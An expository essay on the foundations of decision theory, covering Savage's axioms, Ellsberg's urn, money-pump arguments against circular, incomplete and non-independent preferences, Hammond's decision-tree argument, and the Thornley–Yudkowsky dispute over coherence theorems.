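If numerical probabilities fitted the first three comparisons, we could add up the probabilities on each side. Together, the events on the left contain every state once, and those on the right contain a, b and d twice each. So 1 would be more than twice the probability of "a, b or d", and "c or e" would be more probable than "a, b or d", which contradicts the last comparison. Yet the full ranking of all 32 events satisfies all the rules.

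Savage's sixth axiom excludes such cases by supplying many small events for comparison. He suggests tossing a coin of your own choosing. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences. Suppose the agent considers these equally probable, and would rather bet on horse A than on any 409 of them, but would rather bet on any 410 of them than on A. The probability of A must then lie between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, or between about 0.3994 and 0.4004, and more tosses narrow the range further. The coin doesn't have to be fair. Savage needs only partitions that are nearly even, in that no group of r parts is more probable than any group of r + 1, and he proves from the sixth axiom that the agent has them. In the limit, exactly one probability distribution fits the ranking.

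This requires infinitely many states, so Savage's theorem doesn't apply to a three-horse race on its own, only to a race together with something like the coin. The probabilities are also only finitely additive. Savage agreed with de Finetti about this, and said he knew of no argument that consistency requires countable additivity.

Once Savage has derived probabilities, he uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to derive utilities. He first proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same finite list of outcomes with the same probabilities, so he can treat each such act as a lottery. The agent values a 0.6 chance of the trip equally whether it depends on a horse or a coin. Savage then shows that preferences among these lotteries satisfy independence and continuity, as the proof requires. A seventh axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.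 Years later, Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn found, to Savage's surprise, that the seven axioms together imply that utility is bounded, so there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

The LessWrong post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* favours this approach because Dutch book arguments seem already to assume some form of expected utility maximisation. That is a little unfair to de Finetti, who derives the weighted sum rather than assuming it, but he does have to assume that acceptable bets are still acceptable when combined. Savage doesn't need this assumption, because he never adds the payoffs of two acts.

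### What the axioms cost

For an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, his theorem gives more than the no-arbitrage theorem. It gives the agent with logarithmic utility, which accepted a bet on a coin but refused to double it, a curved utility function and a probability of 1/2 for heads that doesn't change with its wealth. It also gives utilities to outcomes other than money, such as a week at the seaside. Only one probability distribution fits the agent's preferences, whereas a few prices are usually consistent with a range of distributions.

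Savage's derivation requires the agent to have preferences among a huge number of acts. Three states and three outcomes already allow 27 acts, most of which nobody will ever offer, whereas a bettor in de Finetti's theorem only has to accept some gambles. Savage considered letting some acts be incomparable and guessed that this would be a blind alley, though he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter. Nau reports that when theorists drop completeness, the requirement that any two acts be comparable, but keep state-independent utility, they need further conditions to get even a set of probabilities paired with utilities.

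Savage wanted to infer preferences from choices, and he saw that this was hard even for everyday options. If a man who feels hot prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer, he will choose the swim, and we won't learn which of the other two he prefers. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, drawing two of them at random, and giving him whichever of the two he ranked higher. This works only if someone can provide all three.

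Some of the acts that Savage's theory requires are impossible. He compares outcomes by comparing constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. In one of his examples, a person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. If owning the suit is an outcome, her preferences violate the third axiom. Savage replies that the real outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. Her preferences then satisfy the axiom, but the theory now includes a constant act that gives her a refreshing swim with friends even when the picnic is in a dry field. Describing outcomes more fully, so that their value doesn't depend on the state, reduces the number of states in which they can occur.

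Savage admitted that outcomes in his sense are an idealisation, perhaps one that we can never approximate well. How much a man enjoys a convertible he buys, for example, depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm and whether someone in his family falls ill. In practice people analyse a "small world", in which owning the car counts as an outcome although its value is still uncertain. Savage said he could give no general rule for choosing a small world.

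The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on an assumption that the axioms don't guarantee, namely that utility is the same function in every state. State-independence requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state, but the agent could still gain more from the trip in one state than in another. The theorem shows that only one distribution fits if the assumption holds, and, as with the vineyard owner, no choice between acts can confirm that it does.

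Expected utility is easier to give up. *Bayes Without Bernoulli* derives probabilities in Anscombe and Aumann's framework without assuming or implying that the agent maximises expected utility. Someone who makes Allais's choices can therefore still have a probability for every event. Daniel Ellsberg found choices that are inconsistent with having such probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can choose between bets that pay as follows:

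| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, because they know that a third of the balls are red. They also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", because they know that two thirds are black or yellow. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) to be greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so black must be more probable than red. No probability distribution satisfies both requirements, and a curved utility function can't reconcile them, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

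The choices violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and the two combined bets both pay $100 if it is yellow. Under the principle, changing what both bets pay on yellow shouldn't affect the choice between them, but here it reverses the choice.

Border describes a version with a second urn, which contains 30 balls of each colour. Subjects choose which urn to draw from, first to win $100 if the ball is red or black, and later to win $100 if it is red or yellow. Many choose the urn with known contents both times. These choices are inconsistent only if red is equally probable in both urns, which an eccentric subject could deny. Savage reportedly chose against his own axioms in one of Ellsberg's examples, as did the economist Jacob Marschak, but Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not.

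Defenders of the axioms can call such choices mistakes. Savage meant his axioms mainly for checking his own decisions, and he compared violations to errors in logic. When he noticed that his preferences were circular, he felt uncomfortable and easily reversed one of them. He conceded that he couldn't refute someone who preferred to follow their own taste. The urn choices are harder to call mistakes than circular preferences are, because many people who understand that their choices conflict with the axioms still don't want to change them.

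Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, tried to show what is wrong with the choices by imagining a fair coin toss. Suppose you plan to bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The alternative is to bet on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails. If you have the usual preferences, you prefer the first plan's bet however the coin lands. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give you an even chance of $100, whatever is in the urn. Ellsberg discussed criticisms by Raiffa and Pratt, and the value of randomisation, in his doctoral dissertation.

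Raiffa's argument assumes, as Anscombe and Aumann did, that it doesn't matter whether a chance device operates before or after the uncertain event. Someone who dislikes unknown chances can agree that the complete plans are equally good. But once the coin has landed heads, she holds either a bet on red, with a chance of 1/3, or a bet on black, with a chance that could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the coin no longer cancels out the unknown proportion. She does have to accept that she is indifferent between the plans before the toss and will prefer one of them afterwards, whichever way the coin lands.

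Critics of the axioms think the urn reveals a real difference that Savage's theory leaves out. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, observe that anyone who accepts his axioms must treat the probability that Donald Trump wins re-election in the same way as the probability of heads on a fair coin. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not always be convincing, since it is exact for a bet on red but much weaker for a bet on black.

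Other rules do fit the usual choices. If the agent judges each bet by its lowest expected value over all possible proportions, a bet on red is worth a third of the prize and a bet on black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth two thirds and "red or yellow" one third. In his dissertation, Ellsberg explored less extreme rules, including one that combines a best estimate of the probabilities with the best and worst cases.

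Nau drops the sure-thing principle and keeps betting rates. In his theory, an agent might have coherent rates of 1/3 on each colour for very small stakes. But her rate on a colour falls as she buys more tickets on it, and it falls faster for black than for red, so at $100 she prefers to bet on red. The prices for small bets still imply a probability distribution, but it doesn't determine her choices between large bets.

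## Whether exploitation also supports the preference axioms

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage rest on axioms about preferences and involve no opponent. Many people still defend the axioms by arguing that an agent that violated them would lose money needlessly.

The usual argument that exploitation supports the preference axioms relies on a *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book isn't enough on its own, because it exploits only the agent's betting rates. An agent with coherent betting rates may still have circular preferences, and an opponent can profit from those through trades that involve no uncertainty.

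### Circular preferences

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), tries to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with arguments of this kind. He begins with a job candidate in 1955 who is comparing three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because she cares more about rank than about $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the higher rank.

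She holds A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. The argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small amount to swap the second for the first.

If the candidate knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid the loss. She sees that once she holds B she will pay to return to A, so exchanging C for B would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather keep C, so she stops trading after paying $20 for it, a price she was willing to pay.

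Gustafsson changes the offers to exploit a candidate who looks ahead. She again holds A, and the dean will make up to three offers, stopping when she accepts one. First he offers to leave her alone for $20, then to exchange A for B, and then to exchange A for C. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. She would accept the second, since refusing it would leave her with C and she prefers B to C. Refusing the first would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

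Paying is sensible if she knows what she would do later. Gustafsson agrees, and says he is criticizing her preferences rather than her first choice, because she could keep A for free if her preferences weren't circular. If those preferences stay the same after small changes in her wealth, the dean can add earlier and slightly larger demands until she pays more than a million dollars to be left alone.

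Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force them to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. A critic who sees no fault in being exposed to an imaginary Dutch book can reject this premise too.

### Keeping to a plan

The candidate could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, and it leaves her with A and all her money.

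The difficulty comes at the last offer, when she prefers C to A. Gustafsson says that if she refuses it, she acts against her own preference. If adopting the plan changed her preference, she escaped by giving up the circular preferences, which he thinks she should have done anyway. She might instead care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. He considers this irrational, because her reason for adopting the plan no longer applies.

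She could also try to describe the outcomes more finely, and say that "A, after paying for nothing" is worse than A with $20 less. But Gustafsson allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he considers a missed chance to have A for free a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film.

These replies rely on a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*, which says that which choices are rational depends only on what can still happen. The principle is plausible, but it is awkward in an argument about losing money, because someone who can keep to a plan ends up richer than someone who can't.

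### Incomplete preferences

Thornley describes an agent that can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. It still can't choose with the extra dollar, so it has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album.

Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It may therefore exchange A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it a dollar worse off.

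The agent need not make both trades, and if it stops after the first, the opponent has only exchanged an album for an egg. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that follows this policy will not accept A after giving up A+.

This policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. The policy requires Z. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

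Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump fails, but for a different reason. He thinks the agent should refuse the first trade, because it may lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything better. He then turns this caution into a stronger pump. The agent holds the egg, and the opponent will make up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
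3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent has no preference at the fourth offer, so it might accept. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album and paying $1, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album. A cautious agent accepts the third offer. At the second, it is choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, with no prospect of anything better. The cautious agent pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

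Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An agent that has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2, and one that has refused the album won't take the album and pay $1. The agent ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

Gustafsson again appeals to separability. By the fourth offer, the free album is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting the album for $1. He therefore thinks the agent should be cautious earlier, even if it is certain that it would refuse the $1 offer. That is hard to accept, because an agent that knows it will refuse has nothing to guard against. The policy protects the agent as long as the agent follows it, even if rationality doesn't require it.

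An agent could also decide at the start of a series of trades how to resolve each gap in its preferences. For example, it could act throughout as if it preferred the egg. This also prevents the loss, but during that series nobody could distinguish the agent from one with complete preferences.

### Choices made as uncertainty resolves

In Gustafsson's example, someone violates independence by preferring a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed in, so independence requires someone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 2/3 chance of $1 million.

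To see how his pump works, suppose this person has a ticket that depends on a die and then a coin. If the die lands on 1 to 4, she tosses the coin for $3 million. If it lands on 5 or 6, she gets nothing. An opponent says that unless she pays him $100 before the die is rolled, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss if the die lands on 1 to 4.

She knows she would accept the million. Refusing to pay therefore gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have had the same ticket and $100 more, however the die and the coin landed.

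A similar pump works on someone who makes Allais's choices, preferring A₁ to B₁ and B₂ to A₂. Suppose a coin toss will give her B₁ on heads and A₂ on tails. After the toss, she would pay $2 to exchange B₁ for A₁ or A₂ for B₂. But as Border's calculation showed, exchanging in both cases gives her the same overall chances as never exchanging. Before the toss, she therefore sees the later offers as a way to lose $2 and will pay $1 to cancel them, although she could have paid nothing by refusing every offer.

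She too could escape by planning to refuse the later exchange, but when the time came she would have to turn down something she preferred. She can defend this if she thinks that risks she has already run still matter, but not if she accepts separability.

*Money pumping*, a LessWrong post, shows that if an agent satisfies independence and trades one lottery for another it prefers, the new lottery must be better after at least one result of the next draw. An opponent therefore can't be certain of making the agent take a loss and end up back where it started.

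These pumps don't assume completeness, but they work only on agents that strictly reverse a preference. The independence axiom also rules out preferring one lottery to another but becoming indifferent when both are mixed with a third. To cover that case, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and the premise that making one prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. An agent that judges lotteries only by their worst prize rejects this premise, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

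For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Someone who would accept no risk of sudden death for a second candy bar would also pay a fixed sum to remove that risk, however small it was. The opponent has to give up something in exchange for the payment, but it can be arbitrarily small.

### Hammond and Seidenfeld

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used decision trees, rather than an exploiter, to derive the independence axiom. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) presents a machine-written summary of Hammond's paper, and Hammond called the summary very good. Hammond considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite tree. He calls the rule *consequentialist* if acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in any two trees that make the same consequences achievable. The rule is *consistent*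 if the options it names at a choice point don't depend on how the agent got there.

In one tree of the die example, she chooses between the certain million and the coin toss after the die has landed. In the other, she chooses before the roll between a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of $3 million. If she would take the million over the coin toss when that was the only decision she faced, consistency requires her to take it after the roll too. Consequentialism then requires her to choose the 2/3 chance of $1 million in the other tree.

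If these premises hold for all finite trees, the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent. If its preferences are also continuous, the agent maximizes expected utility. Hammond can also derive subjective probabilities if the agent's choices don't depend on the state when the state doesn't affect what the agent receives, the same outcomes are available in every state, and the agent ranks at least three of them differently.

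A critic can reject either premise. An agent that keeps to a plan violates consistency, because its earlier plan affects its later choice. An agent that looks ahead but can't commit itself violates consequentialism, because what it ends up with depends on when it has to choose. Levi reports that Hammond hoped to settle much of the controversy over ordering and independence by drawing out the implications of an "almost unquestioned" hypothesis, that acts are valued by their consequences. But Hammond's condition is stronger than this hypothesis, because someone who cares only about consequences can still secure a result in one decision tree that she can't secure in another.

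Katie Steele also criticises Hammond's argument in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), and proposes a related argument based on sure losses over time. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond returns to decision trees and recasts the standard as avoiding consequences the agent can predict it will regret.

Hammond doesn't show that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options. Under his rule, at least one option is always acceptable, and if two are, he treats them as equally good. An agent that couldn't compare the two and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that even if behaviour can be represented by complete preferences, it remains open whether people should have such preferences when they compare their options.

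In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argues that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, while Levi's way of giving up a complete ordering does not. His argument relies on replacing an option at a later choice point with another that the agent likes equally well. Suppose someone values each of two lotteries at $10, but values a coin toss between them at only $8. Replacing each lottery with $10 after the toss turns the gamble into a certain $10. This raises its value by $2, even though the person likes each lottery exactly as much as the $10 that replaced it.

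Someone who rejects independence can reply that she doesn't accept these replacements. Rabinowicz writes in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* that Seidenfeld tried to answer this objection with a separate proof of the substitution principle, and the two continued to argue about it.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, has argued that many different theorems lead to expected utility. He claims that an agent that avoids choices that are bad by its own standards behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. Other writers have used this claim to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

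Thornley replies that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as expected-utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch books involve losses, but Thornley says they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. Money pumps do constrain preferences, but only given premises that might be false, such as separability.

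A commenter under Thornley's post objected that every theorem has assumptions, and offered another theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any world to any other, and no circular series of moves has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, which falls far short of establishing expected utility.

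The commenter's better reply was that nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English. If we add that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, Yudkowsky's claim describes the complete class theorem. Thornley agreed with the amended statement. The commenter also said that other people had already noticed that an agent can avoid losses without having preferences about everything. They ended up agreeing on what the theorems prove, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley's correction still matters, because an agent that has a gap in its preferences and follows his policy avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

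With infinitely many choices, even an expected-utility maximiser may be unable to avoid dominated strategies. Gustafsson imagines an exploiter who keeps offering a person more money. The person can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she would have done better to stop one step later. Gustafsson concludes that forgoing a sure benefit isn't always a sign of irrationality, and he limits his argument to agents that pay for what they could have kept for free.

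### What the no-arbitrage theorem contributes

Suppose an agent has a single price for every gamble and accepts any combination of bets that it would accept separately. The agent is open to a sure loss unless its prices are expected values under some probability distribution. For such an agent, the no-arbitrage theorem comes close to the theorem that Thornley says is missing.

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation, the sure-loss argument yields the expected value of money rather than expected utility. It also assumes much of what the preference axioms would supply. Giving each gamble a single price makes it comparable with any amount of cash, and the additivity of prices plays much the same role as the independence axiom.

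Without these premises, an agent can avoid sure losses even if its choices don't follow any single probability distribution, as with the bettor who has separate buying and selling prices or the agent that looks only at its worst state.

Thornley's claim that Dutch books place no constraint on preferences is right if beliefs and preferences are separate. For de Finetti, however, a betting rate is a preference between a ticket and a sum of money, so Dutch books do constrain some preferences, though not those among professorships or wedding albums.

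### From acyclic preferences to expected utility

Wentworth proposed that the asset-pricing theorem bridges the gap between acyclic preferences and expected utility. Consider an agent that ranks a trip round the world above a week at the seaside and the seaside above staying at home. Its preferences contain no cycles, and its prices for bets allow no sure loss. To conclude that it maximises expected utility when choosing among these outcomes, we need several more premises:

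| Further premise | What happens without it | Whether exploitation supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can compare any two outcomes | It may have no preference between the trip and home, although any utility function that fits its other preferences ranks the trip higher | Only if it ignores options it has turned down |
| Some currency measures the value of every outcome | The utility of the seaside could be anything between those of home and the trip | No, since a ranking without cycles is enough to stop the pump |
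| Every gamble in that currency has a single price | Several distributions may fit, and none may explain what the agent refuses | No, since the agent can refuse to trade |
| Acceptable bets add up at the stakes involved | The agent may look only at the worst state | Not if it judges its total position before the state is known |
| More of the currency is better in every state | An opponent may take money from an agent that is glad to lose it | No, since the agent doesn't consider this a loss |
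| A unit of the currency has the same value in every state | The weights combine belief with the value of the currency | No, since the agent can be coherent either way |

The currency has to be utility, or something proportional to it such as Smith's prize tickets. Money won't work because an agent with curved utility for money values bets additively only when the stakes are small, and the choice between a safe week at the seaside and a gamble on the trip isn't a small bet. Measuring utility, or anything proportional to it, requires assumptions about how the agent values chances.

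The exploitation argument most strongly supports the absence of cycles in preferences, which is where the derivation begins, but most of the mathematics comes from additivity. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that an agent that violates independence can still rank its options and choose consistently, without having to rank them by expected utility.

Another LessWrong post, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, derives both probability and expected utility from arguments about losses. It assumes that the agent must always choose something, which the post treats as a reason to assume completeness. It also assumes a currency that is divisible into small enough amounts that the agent will pay for any preference, and plentiful enough to outweigh any preference. Finally, it assumes that the values of contracts paying in this currency don't depend on each other or on how much money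 the agent has.

The post proves that we can add such a currency to any preferences over outcomes without changing those preferences, although some amounts may have to be infinite or infinitesimal. It describes the money and the contracts as imaginary, and does little to explain why an agent should care about losing them.
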